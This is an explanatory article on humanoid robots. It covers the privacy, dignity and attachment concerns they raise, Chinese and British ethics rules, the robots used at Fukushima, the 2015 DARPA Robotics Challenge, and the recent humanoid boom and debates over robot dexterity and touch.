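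According to the paper, a robot's social signals are also part of its surveillance. When a humanoid turns its head and makes eye contact, it may be recording the person it is looking at. People can't easily refuse to be observed while interacting with the robot, and talking to it doesn't mean they agree to be recorded. Guests and passers-by may not have agreed to anything.

Most of this applies to any robot with a camera, and one that looks nothing like a person can still seriously breach privacy. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that test versions of the Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner a few centimetres high, had photographed people at home, including a woman on the toilet, and that workers hired to label the pictures had shared some of them online. The maker, iRobot, said the test users had agreed to the recording.

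A humanoid could see more of a home than a low robot without hands, because its cameras are at the height of a person's head and it can open doors and drawers. When 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid Neo in October 2025, it said that a remote operator could, with the owner's permission, take control for chores the robot had not learned. The operator sees the home through the robot's cameras. A wheeled robot with arms and a raised camera would create nearly the same privacy problem, though its owner might more easily remember that it is a recording device.

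The dignity argument concerns people's independence and worth. Companies advertise humanoids as carers for the elderly, but Lemaignan and colleagues cite research in which some older people living alone found certain robot companions infantilising. They also object that replacing care workers with humanoids suggests that care has little value as human work. One reply is that some people would rather have a machine than a stranger help them wash, and a rule against humanoid carers would take that choice away. Lemaignan and colleagues partly allow for this, since they call for personal choice and want future users to take part in the design.

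### Where a human form may help

Even these critics accept that a human-like form benefits robots for autistic children. A plausible reason is that a child practising how to recognise a smile, imitate a wave or take turns in a conversation needs a robot with something like a face or arms. The robot's face can also be simpler and more predictable than a person's. Kaspar was designed at the University of Hertfordshire for this kind of work. Its face made adults uneasy in a short video in Gray and Wegner's experiment, but it may still be useful to a child who sees it every week.

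But a good result with a humanoid doesn't show that its shape was responsible. For *Improving Social Skills in Children with ASD Using a Long-Term, In-Home Social Robot* (2018), Scassellati and colleagues put Jibo, the limbless tabletop assistant near the bottom of the ABOT scale, in the homes of 12 autistic children for a month. The children played social games with it for about half an hour a day, and they became better at sharing attention with adults even when the robot was absent. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes, but the children did not need a robot with a human body to take part.

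Paro, a furry robotic seal, is one of the best-studied robots in dementia care. Moyle and colleagues tested it with 415 residents of Australian care homes in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017). Some residents received the working robot, some the same seal with its robotic functions off, and the rest their usual care. Residents with the working seal talked to it and looked at it more than those with the switched-off one. They were also less agitated in video recordings than residents under usual care, although scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the groups.

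The case for a human form is strongest when a robot teaches something that involves a face or a gesture. An animal shape can work for a robot meant to give comfort or company, and people expect such a robot to understand less.

### Rules about honesty and attachment

In 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British funding body, helped bring together experts who wrote five principles for robotics. According to one principle, robots are manufactured artefacts whose machine nature should be transparent, and designers should not make them deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users.

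The group did not object to a toy or companion that seems to have feelings, since many people enjoy the illusion. It asked that users always be able to find out how the illusion works. The principles were advice without legal force. They also would not have settled the case of Sophia, because the public misunderstood its abilities even though its machinery was in plain view.

China is now considering binding rules for humanoids, which its companies increasingly sell as companions. In June, the manufacturer UBTech introduced a line of androids with silicone skin and more than 20 emotional expressions and states (Eastern Eye, 2026). Buyers can customise their appearance, and premium versions cost around $137,000.

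On 30 November 2026 China's science ministry published ethical guidelines for research on intelligent robots of any shape. According to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*, robots must carry a clear mark of their identity and must not imitate humans in a way that leads to mistakes. Developers of companion robots must give users a way to end the relationship and may not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment. The provision closest to the problem with Sophia, reported in ITHome's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, bars developers from exaggerating their results and requires them to correct misleading statements promptly.

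Two days later the industry ministry proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. Global Times (2026) reports that a humanoid would have to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on. Eastern Eye instead describes an announcement each time the robot starts, followed by periodic reminders. People could easily ignore a permanent light or label, and a spoken reminder would interrupt the conversation. Neither would necessarily prevent attachment, because people can become fond of something they know is a machine.

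The proposal would require manufacturers to limit "excessive emotional companionship" and prevent their robots from encouraging users to become emotionally dependent. Users would have to be able to switch off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. According to TRT Haber's *Çin, insanların robotlara aşık olmasını önlemek için yeni kurallar hazırladı*, the ministry's reason is that distorted emotional bonds with robots threaten people's dignity and their physical and mental well-being. The ministry still wants basic companion functions to stay available without extra payment, especially for older people.

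"Excessive" will be hard to define, since two people might spend the same number of hours with a robot, one because it helps her through a lonely winter and the other because it has replaced his friends. The science ministry's ban on optimising for attachment looks easier to check, because an inspector can examine what a company measured and rewarded when it trained the software.

People can become emotionally dependent on software that has no body. China already introduced rules for AI companion apps in July 2026, and Hindustan Times' *China proposes rules to prevent people from getting emotionally attached* reports that platforms have to respond when users become infatuated with artificial partners. The new standard would cover humanoids, so it presumably wouldn't apply to a companion shaped like a seal or a lamp, even one that ran the same software as a humanoid.

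Users would have to actively confirm that they want any intimate physical contact before it happens. This is simple enough for an embrace but harder for a care robot that washes people or lifts them out of bed, because the drafters will have to decide whether such contact counts as intimate and who can confirm it for a person with advanced dementia.

The data rules address several of the privacy problems that Lemaignan and colleagues raise. Companies would need informed consent to collect data, and their robots would have to protect privacy automatically in private settings. Companies would also have to encrypt biometric data such as face scans, delete data within set time limits and permanently erase everything when a robot is scrapped. Users could demand deletion too, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). Each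 robot would carry a unique code that nobody can alter, which should make it easier to trace who is responsible for it. Guests remain a problem because the owner's consent does not cover them.

None of these requirements is in force. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, describes the document as a plan to write a standard, though news reports often call it a draft standard. Public comments were open from 3 to 9 December. The plan is part of a package of nine mandatory standards, which also covers electrical and mechanical safety. ABC Color reports that the drafters have 18 months and that UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are taking part alongside universities and public bodies. The manufacturers know what is technically possible, but they also benefit from rules that are easy to meet. If the work takes the full 18 months, the text will be ready around the middle of 2028.

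## What disaster robots showed about shape, 2011 to 2015

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and hydrogen explosions tore open several buildings. Radiation then kept people out of rooms built for people, with stairs, doors and hand-turned valves. Kato and Honda had argued that a robot needs a human shape to work in such places. Fukushima was a natural test of that argument, because the plant's owner, TEPCO, had good reason to use any machine that worked, whatever its shape.

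### The machines that went in

Asama (2014), in *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima*, reports that TEPCO and its partners had used more than 30 types of robotic technology by the end of 2013. He mentions no humanoids. The table lists some of the machines in the order they started work.

| Start | Machine | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2011 | concrete pumps with long booms | poured cooling water into unit 4 |
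| 6 April 2011 | unmanned diggers and dump trucks | cleared 20,000 m³ of outdoor debris in seven months |
| 17 April 2011 | PackBot, small and tracked, with an arm | measured radiation, temperature and oxygen indoors |
| 24 June 2011 | Quince, small and tracked | surveyed upper floors |
| 18 June 2013 | tracked base with an arm on a mast | inspected high and narrow places |
| 25 July 2013 | ASTACO-SoRa, a heavy machine with two arms | cleared debris inside unit 3 |
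| 13 November 2013 | underwater robot | found a leak from a containment vessel |

The two PackBots came from iRobot, the maker of the Roomba. According to Scientific American's *Robot measures radiation at Fukishima Daiichi site, verdict unclear*, each weighed 10.9 kg, could lift about 13.6 kg and could climb stairs on its tracks. The cooling water made the air in unit 2 humid, which fogged up the camera.

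Quince was built by the Chiba Institute of Technology and other Japanese organisations. On its first mission, it failed to sample the water in a flooded basement or install a gauge there. It later surveyed the third and fifth floors of unit 2, but its communication cable snapped on the way back from the fifth floor, stranding it in the building. Its builders had added the 450-metre cable because a radio link would have failed inside the thick walls, as it would have for a humanoid.

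As the work moved into flooded and confined spaces, the machines looked even less like people. Hitachi describes a shape-changing robot and small, boat-like submersibles, both for inspecting inside a containment vessel. The University of Manchester developed AVEXIS, a small swimming robot that identifies radioactive fuel in water. Toshiba sent a four-legged robot, which ran into trouble during a survey beneath some venting pipes. The survey succeeded only after engineers proposed changes.

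Opinions differ on how much the robots achieved. Asama, who was on the project team that advised on remote-controlled machines, says the robots contributed significantly. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018) calls the robotic response largely ineffectual. The robots were much better at measuring and clearing than at repairing anything, and people still did some of the dangerous work. A local councillor told Fortune that untrained labourers had scooped up highly radioactive water with dustpans (*Robots have failed Fukushima Daiichi and Japan*, 2013).

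### Why ASIMO stayed away

Many people asked Honda on Twitter why ASIMO wasn't helping. Honda replied that the robot was still in development, The Japan Times reported in *Domestic robots failed to ride to rescue after No. 1 plant blew* (2012). Experts told the newspaper that the main obstacle was radiation, which could damage the robot's circuits. Ackerman and Guizzo write more simply, in *Honda Using Experimental New ASIMO for Disaster Response Research*, that Honda had designed ASIMO for offices and that it could not have coped with any extreme environment.

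Radiation alone does little to favor one robot shape over another, since Quince needed protection too. Its builders covered the controller with 13 mm of lead, which raised the robot's weight from about 26 kg to 47 kg. Quince, a low tracked robot, could carry the extra 21 kg, but the same load would have been a serious problem for the motors and balance software of the 48 kg ASIMO.

The PackBots were also ready to use. iRobot had made about 3,500 of them, and soldiers had used them in Iraq and Afghanistan. Eiji Koyanagi, who led the Quince project, said "Packbot was ready like cup noodles," whereas his own team had to start by kneading the dough. Japan had paid for nuclear-accident robots after a fatal accident in 1999, but nobody kept them in service, and two ended up as exhibits. So the order in which robots entered the plant partly reflects which countries had prepared. It doesn't show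 that humanoids failed at the work, because none attempted it.

Honda's next machines are more informative, because its engineers could choose any shape. In November 2011 Honda presented a remote-controlled arm for opening and closing valves, mounted on a self-propelled base. The machine after that was used at Fukushima. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, reports that Honda built it partly because many customers had asked about ASIMO, and that TEPCO specified what it needed to do.

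Honda (2013) describes the result as a 1,100 kg robot on tracks that could raise its arm to a height of seven metres. The arm had 11 joints and used ASIMO's methods for moving many joints at once and absorbing the shock of a collision. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) supplied the tracked base, which had a low centre of gravity. The base could not cross a bump higher than 6 cm, so it could not climb stairs, but this job depended more on reaching up than on climbing.

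Honda kept working on a humanoid for disasters. In 2015 its engineers presented an experimental model that climbed vertical ladders and could drop onto all fours in about two seconds. IEEE Transmitter (2017) described Honda's E2-DR, a waterproof humanoid about 165 cm tall and weighing 85 kg, which could climb ladders, crawl around debris and operate for 90 minutes on battery power.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

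The American military's research agency, DARPA, responded to Fukushima with a competition. The DARPA Robotics Challenge began in 2012 and ended with finals in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. Twenty-three teams competed for a first prize of $2 million. Spenko and colleagues' book includes the organisers' account of the eight tasks:

1. drive a small utility vehicle around barriers;
2. get out of it;
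3. open a door with a lever handle and go through;
4. turn a valve wheel 26 cm across;
5. cut a hole in a plasterboard wall with a power tool;
6. do a surprise task, which was pulling a lever on the first day and moving a plug on the second;
7. cross either loose debris or a field of tilted concrete blocks;
8. climb four steps.

Each task was worth one point. Each team had two one-hour runs, and only the better run counted. Ties went to the team that had scored its last point sooner. The robots had no safety ropes or power cables. If one fell or got stuck, its team could go onto the course and reset it, but had to wait at least ten minutes before continuing. A team could skip the vehicle and have its robot walk to the door, giving up two points.

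Human operators supervised each robot from a place where they could not see it directly. For the simulated indoor tasks, DARPA restricted the connection to imitate a radio signal passing through walls. Camera images and other large files arrived in one-second bursts up to 30 seconds apart. The gaps shrank during the run and stopped after about 45 minutes. A slow link of 9,600 bits per second stayed open throughout, but sending a one-megabyte photograph over it would have taken about 14 minutes. Teams whose robots could do more on their own therefore lost less time.

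Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected reports from the teams and watched the videos for *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, and found that no robot was fully autonomous or fully remote-controlled. Typically, an operator pointed out an object, such as the valve, and the software planned the movement. On legged robots, the operator could usually also correct the planned footsteps.

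Most entrants walked on two legs. Seven teams used Atlas, a Boston Dynamics humanoid about 1.8 m tall and weighing around 180 kg. The table lists the eight highest-placed teams.

| Team | Robot and body | Tasks | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | DRC-HUBO: two legs, wheels for kneeling | 8 | 44:28 |
| IHMC | Atlas: two legs | 8 | 50:26 |
| Tartan Rescue | CHIMP: four limbs with tracks | 8 | 55:15 |
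| NimbRo Rescue | Momaro: four legs with wheels, two arms | 7 | 34:00 |
| RoboSimian | RoboSimian: four limbs, with wheels | 7 | 47:59 |
| MIT | Atlas: two legs | 7 | 50:25 |
| WPI-CMU | Atlas: two legs | 7 | 56:06 |
| UNLV | DRC-HUBO: two legs, wheels for kneeling | 6 | 57:41 |

Five of these eight robots combined limbs with wheels or tracks. But another wheeled robot, Aero, scored nothing. Even the best robots were slow. Spenko and colleagues estimate that a healthy adult could have finished in under ten minutes.

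### Who fell

There is no complete count of falls by body type. Atkeson and colleagues report that most humanoids fell and that no two-legged robot got back up by itself. IHMC's Atlas fell on the stairs on the first day. Popular Science's *Twilight of the Bipeds* describes two falls by the Atlas of Hong Kong's team HKU, the first within minutes of the start. TRACLabs' Atlas fell after getting out of the vehicle and leaked hydraulic fluid, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*. Two Japanese two-legged robots also fell, and team NEDO-JSK carried its robot away on a stretcher.

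That makes at least five two-legged robots that fell. At least two robots with wheels or tracks, CHIMP and Aero, also fell, and DRC-HUBO and Momaro nearly did. These counts don't give fair fall rates, because more two-legged robots took part and nobody recorded how far each robot travelled. The difference in recovery is clearer, because people had to help after every fall except one by CHIMP.

The final ranking also does not reflect every fall, because only each team's better run counted. IHMC came second although its robot had fallen. Among the robots of teams that attempted all the tasks, Atkeson and colleagues name only two that would have survived both days without human rescue, CHIMP and WPI-CMU's Atlas. Atkeson belonged to the WPI-CMU team, but it is a matter of record that its robot did not fall in its runs.

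*NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes how the WPI-CMU team detected trouble early. The software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings and stopped the movement if the robot was about to push itself over. An operator then took control. This prevented a fall during the drilling task. The team also worked slowly on purpose, and its first run ended about 30 seconds before the time limit.

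Two-legged walking was probably the most serious source of failure at the finals, but often something else went wrong first. All of the top six teams made a serious operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. A software bug contributed to IHMC's fall on the stairs. Another two-legged robot, from the team AIST-NEDO, fell as it stepped off the blocks because its software had misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm. The same error would probably only have jolted a low robot on tracks, but it made a two-legged robot fall, which risked damage and used up at least a sixth of the available time.

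### Wheels at the knees, tracks on the limbs

DRC-HUBO stood about 1.8 m tall and weighed 80 kg, according to SlashGear's *Here Are The Big Winners In DARPA's Robotics Challenge*. Scientific American's *Korean Robot Takes Home $2M Prize in DARPA Challenge* says the robot could kneel and roll on wheels, which was faster and more stable than walking.

The tipping formula explains much of the advantage. If kneeling lowers the centre of mass to 50 cm and puts the front of the support 25 cm ahead of it, the robot tips forward only at about 27°, compared with less than 8° for a standing humanoid. A kneeling robot can also stop without balancing, which is useful when its operator is waiting for the next burst of images.

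Standing up gave DRC-HUBO height and let it climb the steps. For the choice between debris and tilted blocks, teams took the surface that better suited their robot's body. DRC-HUBO and the other wheeled robots crossed the debris, while every two-legged robot that got that far crossed the blocks. WPI-CMU found that its Atlas jammed when it shuffled through the debris.

CHIMP solved the same problem without walking like a human. It drove on tracks built into its limbs, ploughed through the debris and climbed the steps. Its extra points of contact did not always help, because it got caught on the vehicle while getting out. Momaro finished seven tasks in 34 minutes, ten minutes less than DRC-HUBO took for eight. It skipped the steps, as did RoboSimian.

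Arms at about human height were useful to all of these robots, because the door handle, the valve and the power tools were made for people. The lower half of the body had to carry the arms to each place and hold them steady, which wheels could do for most of the course. Simon Watson, the Manchester lecturer, goes further, calling humanoid development a "vanity project" and preferring tracks for a robot that searches rubble. The finals don't quite support that view, since an Atlas finished second, but CHIMP's climb shows that even stairs don't require two legs.

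People steady themselves with a handrail or a hand on the wall, but no team had its robot use this advantage of a human body on the stairs or the rough ground. Atkeson and colleagues explain that extra contacts make a task mechanically easier but much harder for the software to plan.

### How far the comparison goes

The seven Atlas teams completed 8, 7, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 0 tasks. They had nearly the same hardware, so most of this spread must come from software, operators, preparation and luck. Scores ranged as widely among these teams as across the whole competition, so it is risky to credit DRC-HUBO's narrow win to its wheels. KAIST's engineers had also paid close attention to cooling DRC-HUBO's motors, while overheating shut down forearm motors on Atlas.

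Schaft, the highest-scoring two-legged robot in the December 2013 trials, also did not take part in the finals. Vision Systems Design's *Google’s Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge* lists it first in the trials with 27 points, against 8 for KAIST.

DARPA's choice of tasks favoured human-like bodies in one respect, because two of the eight points required a robot to sit in a vehicle and climb out. At Fukushima, people had driven diggers by remote control instead. The choice also favoured wheels, because the finals had only four steps rather than the industrial ladder in DARPA's original plan. The teams knew most of the tasks and had practised them on replicas, but KAIST still had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that none of the robots could have dealt with the real Fukushima site.

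Two-legged robots have improved since then. In 2017, the University of Tokyo and Kawasaki Heavy Industries presented a life-sized humanoid designed to survive falls and get up again. In *Lifesize humanoid robot is designed to fall over and over and over*, Ackerman (2017) considered this a sensible approach for disaster work. The same year, Boston Dynamics released a video of a newer Atlas doing a backflip. Recent humanoids such as X2-N walk more efficiently than ASIMO did.

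It is harder to say how much more reliably robots now walk in unfamiliar buildings. Atkeson and colleagues complained in 2015 that their field had produced many convincing videos, but that most robots did badly when someone else controlled the test. No later humanoid seems to have run the Pomona course under the same rules.

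## The return of humanoid robots since 2021

In August 2021 Elon Musk announced that his car company Tesla would build a humanoid robot for dangerous and boring work. Tesla had no robot to show, so a dancer in a robot costume performed on stage. Honda had ended ASIMO's development three years earlier, and few people then expected humanoids in factories soon. According to The Economist's article in Hindustan Times, Musk's project, which became Optimus, started the present wave of interest.

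### What had changed since ASIMO

Part of the change was in the hardware. Ritesh Ragavender, who runs the robot maker Reflex, told The Economist that consumer drones had created a market for small, strong and efficient electric motors, which can also move a robot's arms and fingers. Electric cars did the same for batteries. One of the first humanoids in Ludovic Righetti's laboratory at New York University cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent Chinese machine now costs about $50,000.

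Prices have fallen fastest in the last few years. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025. Some of that drop came from Unitree adding a smaller robot. Its first humanoid, the H1, is the size of an adult, while the G1, which followed in 2024, is only about 1.3 m tall. The price of an adult-sized robot has therefore fallen by less than the average.

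Engineers also found a new way to make robots walk. Honda's team had written equations for ASIMO's balance and planned its footsteps for a known floor. Today a program usually learns to walk in a simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program moves a simulated robot, very badly at first, and earns points for staying upright and moving at the requested speed. It loses points for falling. After each round, the software makes the successful movements more likely. A computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once, so the program gets years of practice in hours. Engineers also vary the friction of the floor and push the robot at random, because otherwise the program would learn to walk on only one exact surface.

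Brooks suspects that the large humanoid companies, which reveal little about their software, still use older methods based on the zero-moment point and have added reinforcement learning to them.

Vision-language-action models now do some of the planning for robots that can walk. In *CLIFT* (2026), a Unitree G1 combines such a model with a separate controller trained by reinforcement learning. The model plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time. It sets the angles of the arm and hand joints, but only a walking speed and direction for the legs. The controller converts this plan into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced.

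In July 2026 Google DeepMind presented an AI model that controls a robot's whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes what Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, did when asked to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in the right place. Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, acknowledges that its robots still need to move faster.

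These advances attracted a lot of money. Figure, an American humanoid company, was valued at $39 billion in September 2025, according to *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Unitree's shares rose more than 400% on their first day of trading in August 2026. Musk has said Optimus could bring in $30 trillion in revenue and that Tesla will sell it to the public by the end of 2027. Brooks reports that investors asked why his company bothered to build warehouse robots on wheels when everyone knew humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years.

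Selling task-specific robots is also risky. iRobot, the Roomba maker that Brooks co-founded, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, though this reflects the company's finances more than the merits of its robots' shape.

### The case for a human shape

The economist David Friedman argues that if robots turn out about as capable as people, employers will want to use both and swap one for the other as needed. This is easiest if robots and people are about the same size and shape. Like Kato and Honda, Friedman also notes that a human-shaped robot could use rooms, tools and vehicles made for people.

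A robot with a human shape could also do more than one job. Friedman considers his self-driving Tesla a robot, but it spends most of its time parked. A humanoid robot could drive an ordinary car and then work as a gardener, cook and babysitter. Figure's chief executive describes the choice as between millions of types of robots for separate tasks and "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". A company that built millions of robots with the same body could spread the design cost over all of them, as carmakers do.

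A human shape may also help robots learn. People already do most of the jobs that anyone wants robots to do, so a company can film people doing them. Figure argues that its robots see and move much as people do, which should let them learn from everyday video. If that works, the robots could learn from a huge and growing supply of recordings, whereas a robot with a very different body would need demonstrations made specially for it.

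Friedman adds that evolution has already produced one general-purpose body, which he considers a reasonable starting point for engineers. He doesn't apply these arguments to single-purpose machines. A robotaxi has no use for arms and legs, and he thinks its designers should optimise it for driving. So the case for humanoids depends on jobs that are too varied or too rare to justify a specialised machine.

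### Fitting into the workplace

A human-sized robot can reach the shelf, but working there all day is harder. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), dust and reflections in factories interfere with a robot's perception, and continuous operation heats its components and wears them out. Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend per movement and 10,000 movements a day, such a wire would last about five and a half years, compared with 100 days for a wire that survives only a million bends.

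Legs also make precise handwork harder. The tests in *CLIFT* took place at a table, and one required the G1 to hold a cup carrier with one hand and insert a bottle with the other. The robot had to balance the whole time, and its leg movements kept shifting its cameras and hands. Even a small torso movement could make the bottle tilt, hit the carrier or miss.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the G1's 29 joints, not counting the hands: six in each leg, seven in each arm and three at the waist. Each of the 12 leg joints needs a motor and can fail. That added complexity is reasonable if the robot has to climb stairs, but many factories and warehouses have level floors. If the robot must also work behind a fence because it might fall on someone, the owner has to alter the workplace after all.

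This part of the case is therefore strongest where the owner cannot change the building, and much weaker in a modern factory.

### One body or many

The argument from mass production is easier to judge with numbers, and these invented ones show how the cost per robot depends on volume. Suppose a special machine costs $20 million to develop and $5,000 each in parts, while a humanoid costs $1 billion to develop and $15,000 each in parts, since it has more joints.

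| Machine | Number built | Development per robot | Parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special machine for a rare job | 1,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Special machine for a common job | 100,000 | $200 | $5,000 | $5,200 |
| Humanoid | 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $15,000 | $16,000 |

The humanoid is cheaper than the special machine for the rare job, but costs three times as much as the special machine for the common job. With these figures, a special machine becomes cheaper than the humanoid once a company can sell about 1,800 units. Mass production could therefore make humanoids economical for thousands of small jobs that nobody has automated, while welding robots and robot vacuum cleaners keep the work they have. The comparison assumes that the humanoid works as quickly and as well as the special machine, since an owner would need two humanoids if each were half as fast.

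A company also doesn't have to standardise the whole body to benefit from mass production. Makers of wheeled robots with arms can use the same motors and batteries that made humanoids cheaper. Software used to be a better reason to choose a single body, because a program written for one robot rarely worked on another, but that is changing. According to Parada, a smaller version of DeepMind's model can adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape and different sensors. If robots of many shapes can share one model, a company can have Figure's "general interface" without building a humanoid.

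### Video, force and touch

Brooks quotes an August 2025 report that Tesla workers were wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked things up, so that Optimus could learn to copy them. A month later, in the essay that also covers the history of grippers, he argued that learning from video would not produce dexterous robots, however much video the companies collected.

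Brooks disputes the view that enough data will make robots dexterous. Many people came to that view after speech recognition, image labelling and language models improved enormously by learning from large collections of examples. Brooks replies that in each case engineers had first put the data into a suitable form. Speech recognition, for instance, uses sound-processing methods from the telephone industry, which had worked out what a signal must preserve for a listener to understand it. Writing likewise carries language to readers in other places and times. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, send it to someone else and play it back.

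Touch matters a great deal. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Biologists have found 15 families of nerve cells involved in touch. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and others detect the skin stretching. Muscles and tendons also sense force. A video of a hand shows almost none of this information, because a finger pressing hard on a table can look the same as one resting on it.

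Brooks cites evidence from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled in the box, failed to pick up a match from the table and took about four times as long to complete the task, although she could still see and could feel forces in the rest of her hand.

Controlling a robot by hand during training doesn't fully solve the problem. Brooks cites his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that operators usually can't feel force at the robot's wrists or touch through its fingers, and can do little with those fingers except open and close them. Holson guesses from videos that this limits precision to about 1 to 3 cm. That is good enough for folding towels, which may be why so many videos show robots doing it. He proposes testing robots on harder tasks that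 an eight-year-old could do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off their own hands.

Robot hands also differ from human ones, which complicates the claim that a humanoid can simply copy a person. *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) describes several methods for translating between the two. One preserves the geometric relations that matter for a grasp instead of matching the angles of the human finger joints. Another learns which robot hand positions correspond to where a person's fingertips are. If software has to translate the movements anyway, a close likeness to the human body is more a convenience than a requirement.

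There are good objections to Brooks. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods with enough computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge, so engineers should build in as little of that knowledge as possible. One reader commented under Brooks's essay that sceptics had once said machines could never master language without senses, and that language models had proved them wrong. Another mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is visibly different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work. She couldn't, for example, reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking.

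The match experiment is also limited as evidence about robots, because the woman had learned to use her hands with a sense of touch and then suddenly lost it. A robot could learn from the start to rely on other signals, such as cameras in its wrists. But Brooks doesn't rule out robots that learn from other sensors. He claims that ordinary video of people is not enough.

He also predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, because no laboratory had yet demonstrated real dexterity.

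### Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz

Results from 2026 cast some doubt on that prediction. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced DeepMind's next model for controlling robots. DeepMind had tested it with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and arranged them in trays in the order each car on the line would need them. It corrected gaps in the trays by itself and had a success rate of 96%.

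The loose parts make this work difficult for a conventional factory robot. A welding arm can repeat one stored movement because every car arrives in the same position, but brackets in a bin lie at all angles and on top of one another. Apollo 2 did the job in a real factory, which is better evidence than a laboratory video.

However, DeepMind calls the test a pilot, and the 96% is the company's own figure. Its meaning also depends on what the company counted as a success. If each bracket has a 96% chance of being placed correctly and a tray holds ten, only about 66% of the trays will be completely right. A pilot also doesn't show that the robot is worth its cost, which is what Brooks's prediction was about.

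In the laboratory, DeepMind tried the model on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, moving liquid with a pipette and tying a bow on a gift box. It worked 20% to 30% faster than earlier versions, and its success rate was 30% to 100% higher, depending on the task. On tasks where the success rate doubled, the earlier versions must have failed at least half the time.

Ribbon bends and slips, so the bow seems to count against the view that robots need human-like touch to do delicate work. But DeepMind used touch data as well as video in training, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). The touch data came from a Chinese collection with 5,000 hours of manipulation, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. If the report is right, DeepMind's success supports Brooks on the need for touch data but casts doubt on how long he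 thought progress would take.

The test is less informative about the human form. Moving brackets from a bin to a tray takes only arms and hands, so a pair of arms on a fixed stand might have done it just as well. Legs would help if the same robot then walked to a different job. DeepMind's model can also control Franka Duo, a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers. A fair test of the human form would give Franka Duo and Apollo 2 the same bracket-moving task and compare their speed, errors and cost.

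### Whether robot hands match human hands

Articles from late 2026 disagree about whether robot hands are as dexterous as human hands. The Economist writes that the best ones now match or surpass human dexterity. In a November article, Rachman and colleagues say that mechanical hands are still far less dexterous than human ones. Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news outlet, reports DeepMind's claim that its latest model is approaching human manual skill. In July, DeepMind had still described human-level dexterity as a goal.

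Separating mechanical dexterity from touch resolves much of the disagreement. Mechanical dexterity is how many ways the fingers can move, and how fast, far and strongly. Apollo 2's hand, the SharpaWave, has five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom, roughly as many as a human hand. The best robot hands have quite plausibly caught up with human hands in mechanical dexterity.

The robots' sense of touch has not made similar progress, as Righetti points out in the same Economist article. People can notice even small differences in temperature between the objects they pick up. Righetti's point is partly about software, because even a robot with thousands of sensors in each hand would need a program to interpret the signals.

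Skill also depends on software, since a hand with excellent joints and sensors can still drop a cup if the program controlling it is poor. Robots can now tie a bow and seal a plastic bag, but no robot can match the range of things an ordinary person does by hand each morning. Rachman and colleagues are right about overall dexterity, and The Economist's claim makes sense only if it refers to the hand's mechanism.

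The Economist notes that a dexterous hand, with its many joints, costs more than simple pincers and may be unnecessary for jobs that pincers can do.

### From a good video to a working day

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in the summer of 2026, robots competed in sports from the high jump to table tennis. Unlike a person, a robot that can do a high jump can't necessarily walk across a kitchen. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, explains this with what he calls the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot that has practised a routine thousands of times in simulation can perform it beautifully without taking in its surroundings, so it will crash into an unexpected kerb, wall or small child.

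Engineers can add kerbs to the simulation, and the robot will learn to cope with them. But they have to anticipate each hazard or build a simulation as messy as the real world. Table tennis is a better test than a dance because the robot has to respond to the ball, although the table, the net and the rules never change.

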